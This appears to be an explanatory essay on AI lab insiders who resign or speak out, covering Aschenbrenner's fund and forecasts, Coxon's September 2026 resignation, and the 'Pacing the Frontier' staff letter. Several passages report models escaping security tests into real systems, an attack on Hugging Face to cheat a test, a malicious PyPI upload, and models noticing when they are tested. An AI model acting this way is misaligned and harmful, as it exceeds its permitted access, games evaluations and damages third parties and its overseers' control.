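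The first step of this argument is better supported than the second, because researchers can estimate how much computing power a lab used but have no accepted scale on which a child, a pupil and a researcher stand at equal distances. GPT-4 could beat most pupils in an exam and still fail at simple puzzles. A further 10,000-fold increase might produce an expert, or it might produce a more powerful system with the same uneven abilities. The trend in spending also can't last. Computing power that grows by a factor of 3.2 each year is about a hundred times greater after four years, and would soon require an implausible share of the world's money and electricity. Aschenbrenner accepted this and concluded that AGI would probably come either within the decade or much later.

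Little of Aschenbrenner's argument relied on secrets or other evidence from his time at OpenAI. He wrote that it came from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", meaning talk among people in San Francisco. An academic could have extrapolated the same trends from the same charts, but having worked at OpenAI probably helped Aschenbrenner get a hearing.

Fortune (2025) reported that by October 2025 Aschenbrenner was holding private discussions with technology executives, investors and policymakers who treated him as "a kind of prophet". Several former colleagues at OpenAI thought he was repackaging hype. His influence on policy also had limits. In his essay, he asked rhetorically whether anyone would have put the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates. Dubach pointed out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the US government later authorised exports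 of advanced chips for huge data centres in the Gulf.

### A fund that gains from short timelines

Aschenbrenner started his hedge fund, Situational Awareness, in September 2024. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe. ForkLog reported a minimum investment of $25 million and a return of 47 per cent for the first half of 2025, against about 6 per cent for the US stock market. In March 2026, Fortune described a portfolio built mainly on electricity and computing capacity, which Aschenbrenner expected to be the scarce resources of the AI boom.

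The fund had grown to $45 billion when it nearly collapsed in July 2026. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. A fund that borrows three dollars for each of its own loses all its own money if its holdings fall by 25 per cent, and some of this fund's largest holdings had fallen by about 30 per cent. Banks demanded more collateral, and Aschenbrenner sold most of the fund's listed shares to a rival, Citadel, at more than 10 per cent below the market price. He told investors, "We let you down this month", Sen and Saini reported for Reuters. According to 虎嗅网, the shares he had sold rose by 15 to 29 per cent about a day later. The fund had needed other investors to stay optimistic about AI from week to week, whether or not its forecasts were right.

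Aschenbrenner's forecasts did not become more cautious. On 24 November he sent investors a letter of more than 160 pages, which a stock analyst posted online. He predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). He also reported a loss of 65 per cent for the third quarter, although the fund was still up 88.5 per cent for the year to September.

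A Chinese account of the letter, 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), gives the letter's intermediate dates. Claude would automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95 per cent by November. By the end of 2027, OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning more than $1 trillion a year. Aschenbrenner conceded that he had assumed the curve behind the automation dates and had not fitted it to data.

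These forecasts also concern Aschenbrenner's own investments. His fund bought into Anthropic in early 2025, and by the time of the letter the holding had risen about 14.8 times. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so anyone the letter persuades can buy them and help push up the price. בליזובסקי (2026), in *מכתב שדלף צופה קפיצת ענק בבינה המלאכותית ב־2027*, an article on an Israeli science site, put this conflict of interest in its headline. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that Aschenbrenner also told investors he might reduce the fund's exposure to Anthropic, so he could be selling the shares while the public reads his case for them.

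He may still be sincere. He held these views before he had a fund, and he will lose a lot of money if they are wrong. But he wrote the letter to people who had just lost most of their July balance, which gave him a strong reason to sound confident.

Aschenbrenner, who left OpenAI more than two years ago, also shows that someone can leave a lab without losing touch with the people in it. He married Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, days after the July losses. He has shared an office with Patel and hosted happy hours for researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Readers can't know what he hears from friends, but the letter largely cites sources that any careful outsider could use. As 虎嗅网 noted, its evidence comes largely from figures that the companies publish about themselves, including Anthropic's on how much more code its engineers now produce.

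### Writers who joined Anthropic

Some writers have instead joined a lab. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and wrote a widely read series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic did not announce the hire; Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported it for Fortune in February. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

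He explained the decision in an interview recorded that July, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He thinks a company with a competitive model can reduce risk in ways that nobody else can, by developing safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, trying out rules that governments might later impose, and finding out what advanced AI can do. He gave up little independence by taking the job, because his wife's shares already gave him a large financial interest in Anthropic and nobody would have seen him as neutral wherever he worked. He remains critical of humanity's handling of AI, which he rated "pretty close to a 0" on a scale from 0 to 10.

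Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote long reports for Open Philanthropy on how AI might seek power, had more to lose. He announced his move to Anthropic in November 2025. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* sets out the objections to the move at length. He was going to help write the document that describes how Claude should think and behave, a job he considered important and well suited to his skills. He also wanted direct contact with work he had been writing about from a distance for years.

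Carlsmith negotiated terms before joining Anthropic. The company must approve what he writes about his work there. He can publish anything else, including on AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications staff informally updated about his plans, and he showed them the announcement of his move before publishing it. The terms are generous, but he recognised that informal pressure could still restrain him, and that readers would treat his views on AI differently once he worked for an AI company.

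The announcement is nevertheless franker than most resignation statements. In it, Carlsmith gave a double-digit probability that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's future, and wrote that no company, Anthropic included, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He also wrote that he was more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic. When a reader objected to his taking shares, he replied that he would probably accept them for now and might give them up later. He gave both charitable and personal reasons, and did not rule out that the money could affect him.

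### How leaving affects a writer's judgement

People who leave and then write are not a representative sample of lab staff. Someone who is content with the company's safety work has no reason to resign over it, and someone who leaves for a better-paid job seldom publishes an essay about it. Many worried employees can't afford to leave. A dozen alarming essays by former staff could therefore come from a company where most employees are calm or from one where most are frightened. Kokotajlo's report that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left is more informative because it covers a whole group, though it would be more useful with turnover figures from other teams for comparison.

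Researchers who leave a lab also need a new income, and their audience may want a particular message. Subscribers who came for warnings may lose interest if the writer becomes less worried, and investors in an AI fund are unlikely to welcome news that progress is slowing. A writer who earns a living by reassuring people may likewise lose readers by becoming more worried. Writers can still revise their views under this pressure, as Kokotajlo and his co-authors have done by moving their forecasts in both directions since *AI 2027*. Donations to a non-profit may make such revisions easier than subscriptions or investors' money would, but donors have expectations too.

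Loyalty can make former employees too gentle in their criticism. Brundage worked with dozens of people he admired, and he showed his drafts to two of the executives he had advised. He says clearly in his post that OpenAI is not ready for AGI, but he doesn't say which gaps he had described to the board. The reason may be friendship or confidentiality, and readers can't tell which. Resentment can make a former employee's account too harsh, especially if the company fired them.

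Departures also affect the judgement of the people who remain. When Brundage left in October 2024, OpenAI moved his team's economists under its new chief economist and divided the rest of the team among other groups. Adler and Campbell had gone by the end of November, so the company lost three experienced safety and policy staff in about six weeks. Less than a year later, Tom Cunningham complained that the economists were drifting into advocacy. Brundage had been willing to tell executives what they were doing badly, and he could no longer do that from inside the company, though nobody can show that the team would have stayed closer to research under him.

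### The case for staying

In the post announcing his departure from OpenAI, Brundage advised most people to stay, calling a job there one of the most useful things most people could hope to do. Regulation settles few of the important decisions at frontier labs, so the habits and opinions of their staff matter a great deal. He thought some policy research was better done outside, where writers can criticise the whole industry, but that this was less often true of safety and security work. A researcher who wants to test an unreleased model has to be at the lab that built it.

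Karnofsky argues that a mass departure of worried people would do harm. If everyone who shared his fears left the AI companies, he expects that progress would slow only a little and that less cautious people would take over the work. He thinks many of these companies simply want to win, and he rejects the common view that they would all like to slow down and keep racing only because their rivals do.

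That was in July 2025. By September 2026 his colleague Jack Clark was calling the difficulty of slowing AI a "collective action problem", close to the description Karnofsky had rejected, and Altman had said that developers might have to pace themselves. If more companies are now willing to slow down together, one company's restraint could achieve more than Karnofsky assumed, which weakens his argument for keeping up in the race. It may also strengthen his argument for having people inside the companies who worry about AI, since someone has to persuade each company to accept a joint slowdown and keep to it.

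Staying at a lab has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Carlsmith accepts that cautious people who join Anthropic lend it credibility it may not deserve, and that having so many of them in one company leaves fewer to criticise it from outside. An employee's influence is also very hard to measure, partly because someone who talks a manager out of a reckless release usually can't tell anyone. Employees can believe that things would have been worse without them even if they achieved nothing in five years.

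Carlsmith decided that if he could not do roughly the amount and kind of public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He still works on Claude's constitution and writes independently, according to *Joe Carlsmith*, his profile at the research organisation Forethought.

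## A public resignation step by step: Jacob Coxon in September 2026

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he did not want to take part in a race to build AI that improves itself. Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. On Tuesday 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. The posts had more than 90 million views within a day.

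### The first evening

Coxon planned at least part of the announcement. He gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted anything, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. In the interview, which the Greek news site To Vima republished, he said he had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because it was known for its safety work. He found that work earnest, but he had come to think that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down together.

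News reports disagree about the order of events, but the identification number of each post on X encodes the time it was posted. Coxon's first post went up at 5:04 pm California time. Two of his Anthropic colleagues backed him the same evening, Evan Hubinger at 6:27 pm and Samuel Marks at 11:18 pm. Nolan mistakenly dated the resignation to Monday. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) put Hubinger's reply on the following day, although it came 83 minutes after Coxon's post.

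### What Coxon said about each company

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced the whole thread the same evening. In the thread, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and he added detail in interviews over the next two days. The table sorts his main claims by their basis.

| | What he saw or heard | What he inferred | What he predicted |
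|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Guarded internal discussion, which made it hard to tell what executives really thought | Many staff are there only for the money or have not thought about the stakes | |
| Anthropic | Open debate about the dangers, and no compromises on safety so far | The company stays in the race because it trusts nobody else to act responsibly | Pressure to keep up will lead to skipped steps in overseeing models |
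| The industry | Senior people who express more fear in private than to the press; models that know when someone is testing them | Progress is speeding up and is not under control | Superhuman systems will arrive soon, and things could be out of control by the end of 2027 |

Coxon's most quoted claim was that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was reporting other people's beliefs, and he did not say how many of them believe this or how likely they think it is. The claim also fits badly with his description of OpenAI, where he thought many people had not taken in what was at stake. He can't have meant everyone who builds AI, so readers who saw only that sentence probably overestimated how much the labs' staff agree.

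His claim that neither company is "acting responsibly" is also easy to misread. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) relays an interview in which Coxon told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he did not believe it was cutting corners on safety. The two statements are consistent if he thinks joining the race is irresponsible in itself, as his Wall Street Journal interview suggests. He was criticising a strategy that Anthropic pursues openly and did not accuse it of hidden misconduct.

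The thread mentions three years of research at "both" companies, but Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. TechSpot reported that he moved there in July 2026, which would make it about two months. Either way, he had little time to learn what Anthropic does when a safety problem threatens a release, and he knows OpenAI much better.

Coxon told TIME, in an interview that The Bhutanese reprinted, that no single discovery made him leave. He gave two public examples of what worried him. OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, after running roughly 10,000 AI agents at once for 88 hours. He feared that if AI became as good at AI research as it was at mathematics, each advance would speed up the next. The other example was the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had carried out to cheat on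 a security test.

Coxon's distinctive contribution was his account of private conversations, since an outsider could have reached the same conclusions from the same evidence. Colleagues used words such as "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the approach to self-improving models. Before he left, he talked to many of them about his decision and found that they broadly agreed the industry's course carried serious risks. He said they stayed because they had accepted that the race would go on without them and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

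His forecasts are vaguer than they sound. He told the Wall Street Journal that the industry was on track for some of the most aggressive scenarios, in which "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". He gave no probability and did not say what would count as out of control. He also told CNN, according to Gonzales, that current AI does not threaten civilisation. If 2028 begins quietly, he and his critics will be able to dispute whether he was wrong, because he said only that things "could" be out of control by then.

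Coxon was hopeful about coordination. At a minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement, and he thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' abilities. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon "fails to answer the most essential question", which is what people are supposed to do. That is unfair to his proposals, but he addressed them to companies and governments and ended the thread with an appeal to researchers at the labs, so alarmed readers in other jobs got no advice.

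### What Hubinger and Marks confirmed

Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put his own estimate of the chance of extinction at more than 10 per cent. He agreed that Anthropic, his employer, had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He endorsed Coxon's account of what staff believed, but he did not call Anthropic irresponsible and wrote that he believed it was "trying its best".

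Marks posted in a personal capacity and gave more reasons. He wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years", and that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that nobody could yet align such models dependably, and that researchers had "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". As evidence, he cited models from several developers that had hacked their way out of secure tests and into real companies without being asked. In another line, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), he said that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down".

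A third safety researcher at Anthropic, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

These three are good witnesses to what their colleagues think, though they may overestimate how frightened everyone else is, because all three work on safety and people who worry about AI tend to choose that work. Marks's remark about seniority also supports Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened than they let on, but it is only an impression. The three researchers' opinions are weaker evidence about the risk itself. Researchers who share an employer, test results and many conversations will often agree, so three such opinions count for less than three reached independently.

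Much of the audience cared more about the replies than the resignation. Former lab employees had made such claims before, and the writer Cal Newport was more shocked that people still working at Anthropic agreed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive".

### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic did not immediately comment to the Wall Street Journal, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to TIME. Anthropic later told WIRED that it had consistently acknowledged both the benefits and the dangers of more capable AI, and pointed to its research into how models make decisions. Gonzales adds that Anthropic had already argued for legally enforceable ways for competing companies to coordinate, which is close to what Coxon wanted.

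Dario Amodei, who published an essay on 12 September about slowing AI down, went further. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," he said, as paddo reported. Chief executives rarely say this about someone who has just accused their company of endangering everyone alive. Amodei and Coxon agreed on the danger and the need for coordination, but disagreed about whether a company that sees the danger should keep building in the meantime.

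### Money, interviews and a communications firm

People often suspect that insiders' warnings make the product sound powerful and raise the company's value. Coxon responded in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Anthropic's staff have to stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and that he had left two months short of that, so he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". If TechSpot's July date is right, he was even further from vesting when he left, and would still have had no vested shares.

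Anthropic was then seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, so the shares he gave up could have been worth a lot, though Axios did not estimate their value. Giving them up is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. He still owns equity in OpenAI, which slightly weakens that evidence, but he was harsher about OpenAI than about Anthropic, and a ban on improving models would presumably lower the value of both companies' shares.

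Coxon could benefit from the attention. He told WIRED that he admired *AI 2027* and might produce similar independent commentary, or work for an auditing or transparency body. Gizmodo remarked that he would have more choices than a week earlier. But he had little reason to expect this when he resigned, because similar announcements had never attracted nearly as much interest.

Within days of the post, the newsletter Obsolete mentioned conspiracy theories about it. Crowdfund Insider published an article titled *Questions Arise About Anthropic Researcher Who Predicts AI Doom*. Coxon told Fox News that no third party was involved, but on 24 September the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm called DEY. was booking his interviews.

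Both could be true if he took on the firm after speaking to Fox News, or if he thought the question was about who was behind the resignation. If the firm was already working for him and he knew the question covered it, he misled the audience about his publicity, and people would have reason to trust him less about private conversations that nobody else can check.

An organised launch would not show that he was insincere. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone within a few years has good reason to brief a newspaper first, and someone whose post has just had 90 million views may need help answering calls. It would matter much more if an organisation with a stake in AI policy had recruited him, paid him or written his posts, but a firm booking his interviews is not evidence of that.

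Coxon could be sincere and an amateur and still be wrong. His claim about what people at the labs believe is well supported, at least for safety researchers and some executives. His claim that AI is not under control gained some support on 9 September, the day after he resigned, when Anthropic published a fuller assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The models had been doing security exercises that someone had mistakenly connected to the internet.

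Anthropic had first said that the models seemed to think the systems were part of the exercise. According to Gonzales, the company now called that conclusion too strong and found signs of recklessness. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

The same assessment also contains reassuring evidence. When researchers told the model unambiguously that it was acting on the real internet, it mostly stopped. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. So developers can't yet guarantee how their models will behave, as Coxon said, but that falls well short of showing that losing control is "the default trajectory in the next couple of years", as he believes. That prediction depends on how fast models improve and on whether methods for controlling them keep up, and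 his months at Anthropic don't settle either question. Axios called the insiders' warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but still thought ignoring them would be reckless.

### Leike, Sharma and Hitzig

Three earlier resignations show how varied such statements can be.

| | Jan Leike | Mrinank Sharma | Zoë Hitzig | Jacob Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence | Led safeguards research at Anthropic | Researcher at OpenAI | Pretraining researcher at OpenAI, then Anthropic |
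| Date | May 2024 | February 2026 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Channel | X | Letter on X | Essay in the New York Times | Wall Street Journal interview and thread on X |
| Main concern | OpenAI put products before safety | Several connected crises, including AI | Advertising could manipulate chatbot users | A race to superintelligence that nobody controls |
| Views on X | 6.1 million | About 1 million in two days | | About 150 million in two days |
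| Next step | Joined Anthropic | Planned to study poetry | | Left the industry |

Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He was objecting to one company's priorities, so he could respond by joining a competitor, Anthropic, which he did the same month. Coxon made the same move two years later, but it did not satisfy him because he objected to the competition between the two companies.

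Sharma's letter was harder to interpret. It had four footnotes and ended with a poem, PC Gamer noted. Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" from AI and from "a whole series of interconnected crises". He was proud of his work at Anthropic, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'*. His criticism of the company, quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, was that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", which left unclear what Anthropic had done wrong.

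Hitzig's essay had the clearest target. She pointed out that people tell chatbots about their medical fears, their relationships and their beliefs about God. She argued that advertising built on that record could manipulate them in ways nobody yet has the tools to understand or prevent. She was objecting to a business decision that OpenAI could change and a regulator could investigate. Her warning doesn't depend on a forecast about superintelligence, so readers can judge it without knowing what an unreleased model can do.

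### Why Coxon's post spread further

The published view counts for Coxon's post differ mainly because people recorded them at different times. Axios gave 115 million on Wednesday 9 September, Forlini 150 million on Thursday afternoon and paddo 169 million on Sunday, and a later count was 173 million. Someone who sees a post three times can add three views to the total, so Lichtenberg was wrong to describe the views as "over 100 million accounts".

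Paddo calculated that Coxon had 28 times as many views as Leike. Sharma's letter had roughly 1 million views after 48 hours, while Coxon's post had about 150 times as many after 44 hours.

Coxon explained it as "a question of timing". The Hugging Face attack had been in the news for weeks, so his readers had just seen AI models do something that was once science fiction. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Sharma had written before people knew about the attack or the new model.

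Many of the other researchers who had quit with public warnings had worked on safety, but Coxon had helped build the abilities he now feared, as Booth (2026) stressed in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. Senior colleagues backed him within hours, and within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg also counts Senator Bernie Sanders's push for a pause as part of the reaction, but Sanders had introduced his bill the week before, so some of the political interest already existed.

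How much any of this contributed is conjecture. One of the weaker explanations is Lichtenberg's suggestion that anger about data centres had prepared the public. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey from shortly before the resignation, 64 per cent of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing. But 77 per cent were worried about electricity prices, and people who fear higher bills are not necessarily receptive to a warning about extinction. Opinion had also turned against data centres in February and March, when Sharma's resignation drew much less attention.

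The wording probably helped. Coxon's first post was short, named two famous companies and told readers their own lives were at stake, while Sharma's letter asked them to think about wisdom.

Luck may explain a good deal of the rest. Lichtenberg cites the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, who described an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people encounter it. A few large accounts or X's ranking software could have given Coxon's post an early push, and its popularity would then have attracted more readers and journalists. Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the size of his audience is no reason to believe him more than Sharma or Leike.

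## Speaking from inside: staff letters, personal posts and executives' essays

Coxon resigned before he spoke, but most worried people at frontier labs keep their jobs. They can sign a joint letter or post under their own names. Lab executives can also publish essays and expect press coverage.

### How a joint letter works

An employee who thinks AI research may soon have to slow down doesn't know how many colleagues agree. Saying so alone is risky, because a company can easily dismiss one outspoken researcher. A joint letter helps with both problems. If the organisers collect names before they publish, nobody has to go first, and a company would struggle to punish several hundred people, particularly if its chief scientist is among them.

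The published list also lets signers see who else signed. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge is something everyone knows and knows that the others know. A lab that would slow down only if its rivals did too can't act on their private support, because it has no way of knowing about it.

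*Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It begins with the labs' belief that they could be close to automating AI research, and the risk that AI would then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Society may need "the option to buy time", but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow the whole field. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't say what the tools should be, but one might be a reliable way for outsiders to check how much computing power a lab gives to AI that does AI research.

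The signatories were unusually senior. They included Dario Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon; and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the effort, according to *พนักงานบริษัทเทคโนโลยีกว่า 1,100 คน* (2026), a report on the Thai news site RYT9.

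The number of signatures grew quickly. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 on the first evening. The website later showed 1,171, and Willison recorded 1,324 at the start of August. Many signers still wanted the protection of anonymity. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the list made on the first day, akrolsmir (2026) counted 267 anonymous signatures among the 1,134, nearly a quarter.

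The letter's total of more than a thousand signatures was equal to about 4 per cent of the staff at the three companies that supplied most of the names. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the first evening's signatures by the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. The shares were 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and DeepMind. These figures are rough because LinkedIn doesn't give an exact count of employees, and people who didn't sign may have agreed, disagreed or never heard of the letter.

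Nearly half the signatures came from Anthropic, where signing took little courage because the chief executive had signed and the company had endorsed the text. Some employees may have found it more awkward to refuse. OpenAI also endorsed the text. Meta declined to comment, and its head was publicly arguing for optimism, so a signature from Meta's chief scientist is probably better evidence of conviction than another from an Anthropic researcher.

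### What careful wording buys

Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, thinks its authors attracted so many people through three choices. They asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause" or "shutdown", and didn't spell out that the danger might include human extinction.

As a result, people with very different opinions could sign the same text, and the list of signatures doesn't show how they differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and must coordinate to slow down. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. Another OpenAI employee said he was not in favour of stopping and would fight to keep any pause from lasting forever.

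Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants superintelligence development to stop, criticised the text clause by clause. He was glad it existed and praised its openness about automated research. But he argued that the public will take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of tests and hack companies, while many signatories mean machines that could displace humanity. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz agreed that the word "may" left room for a sentence that blunt, but he thought "stop" would have put off too many signatories.

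Both are probably right. The vague version shows that managers at several competing companies share the concern, which a more explicit letter with 200 names could not have shown. But it is not evidence that more than a thousand insiders expect a catastrophe.

### Asking for brakes, or asking to brake

Some newsrooms turned the request for tools into a demand for a slowdown. ABC13 Houston ran a CNN story under the title *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), though its second paragraph quotes the actual request. WFTV in Orlando made the same change in *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported more precisely that staff wanted help to build the tools for slowing AI "if it ever becomes necessary", and Stan told readers that the letter was "not a call to stop".

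A government could grant the actual request by funding research on verification and opening talks with other countries, while every lab carried on at full speed. To grant the request reported in the headlines, it would have to restrict companies at once, without a reliable way to check that they or their foreign competitors were complying. The error also makes the signatories look like hypocrites who demand a slowdown and then go back to work on the next model. They asked only for a way to slow down, so continuing to work doesn't contradict their request.

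The journalists had some excuse. In a podcast interview that same Tuesday, Sam Altman said developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development", and CNN included his remark in the same story. The word "pace" was also chosen partly because people could read it in more than one way.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, but according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did. No lab paused, and Musk launched a new one, xAI, within months. The pause would have interrupted the labs' work immediately, so most of the people it would have affected didn't sign. Two months later, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement on extinction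 that made no specific request. *Pacing the Frontier* does contain a specific request, but the signatories addressed it to the US government rather than their own employers. That probably made it much easier for executives to sign.

### Posts "in a personal capacity"

The letter's website also carries 76 comments from individual signatories, under a notice that they are "made in a personal capacity" and may not represent any company's views. Yet each comment appears above the writer's employer and usually a job title. Personal posts on X have the same tension when a researcher such as Samuel Marks opens with a disclaimer and then describes what people at AI companies believe.

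The disclaimer tells readers that the company hasn't approved the statement. The company therefore doesn't have to defend it, and two colleagues can contradict each other without either misrepresenting their employer. Employees can also be blunter than a press office. Marks, for example, said that the company's senior staff are more worried than its junior staff, which few companies would announce.

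A disclaimer that the views are personal doesn't release anyone from a confidentiality agreement or protect them from dismissal. It also can't separate the opinion from the writer's job. Evan Hubinger's extinction estimate, for example, was news because of his position at Anthropic. Readers are supposed to give weight to the writer's position but disregard the company, and few do both.

Editors make it harder for readers to separate employees' personal opinions from the company's. Axios put the employer in its headline and the individuals further down, so people who only skimmed the article learned that "Anthropic insiders" were warning of extinction. That was accurate, but it encourages readers to treat the warning as the company's. A disclaimer that views are personal is also less convincing from senior people, because hardly anyone will believe that a chief executive's fears are only personal,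 as a junior engineer's may well be.

### The November dispute over handing decisions to AI

Journalists can also attribute opinions to a company's staff when none of them has posted anything. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November 2026, reported that a "common view inside Anthropic" was that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Unnamed people who knew of the company's internal discussions told Axios that some employees had reached a consensus that people will end up giving such systems authority, and often should.

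This is weak evidence about what Anthropic's staff think. Mills gave no number, and a consensus among people who hold an opinion doesn't show how common that opinion is. The sentence also combines a forecast ("will") with a recommendation ("should"). Ball told Axios that the view was extraordinarily common among people who work on AI safety, but added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." A summary may therefore make a researcher who expects and dreads a loss of human control sound like one who looks forward to it. When an employee posts under their own name, readers can at least check the exact words.

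Mills had better evidence about Amodei because she could quote him. In February he told the New York Times that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI, once society has had time to adapt. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific projects and give orders to human researchers. His essay "Machines of Loving Grace", also from 2024, described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Mills also reported that Amodei wanted humans to stay in charge in many cases, even where they would make worse decisions. Anthropic's spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine it.

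Amodei answered on X the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

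The distinction is a good one and covers most of what Mills quoted, but not the passage about the economy, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. Amodei had offered that idea only as one possibility, though, and said the AI's judgements could derive from human values. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report. The quotations show that he would delegate many decisions to AI, including some about life and death, but not that he wants AI to rule.

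Amodei's competitors had already taken the opposing position without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He meant that they repeated slogans about human control while selling much the same products as everyone else. He had a point, since OpenAI and Meta also build AI that does more and more work unaided. But Anthropic's shares had just fallen below their initial offering price, and he had commercial reasons to deny the story quickly.

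### Amodei's case for slowing down

A chief executive can use an essay to make promises for the company that no employee could make in a post. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on his personal website on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, and he committed Anthropic to a first step.

This was a change of position. Amodei writes that a pause "made little sense" when people proposed it in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models can do both, which in his view makes them "an almost endless gold mine" for researchers. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of ability could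 greatly reduce the danger.

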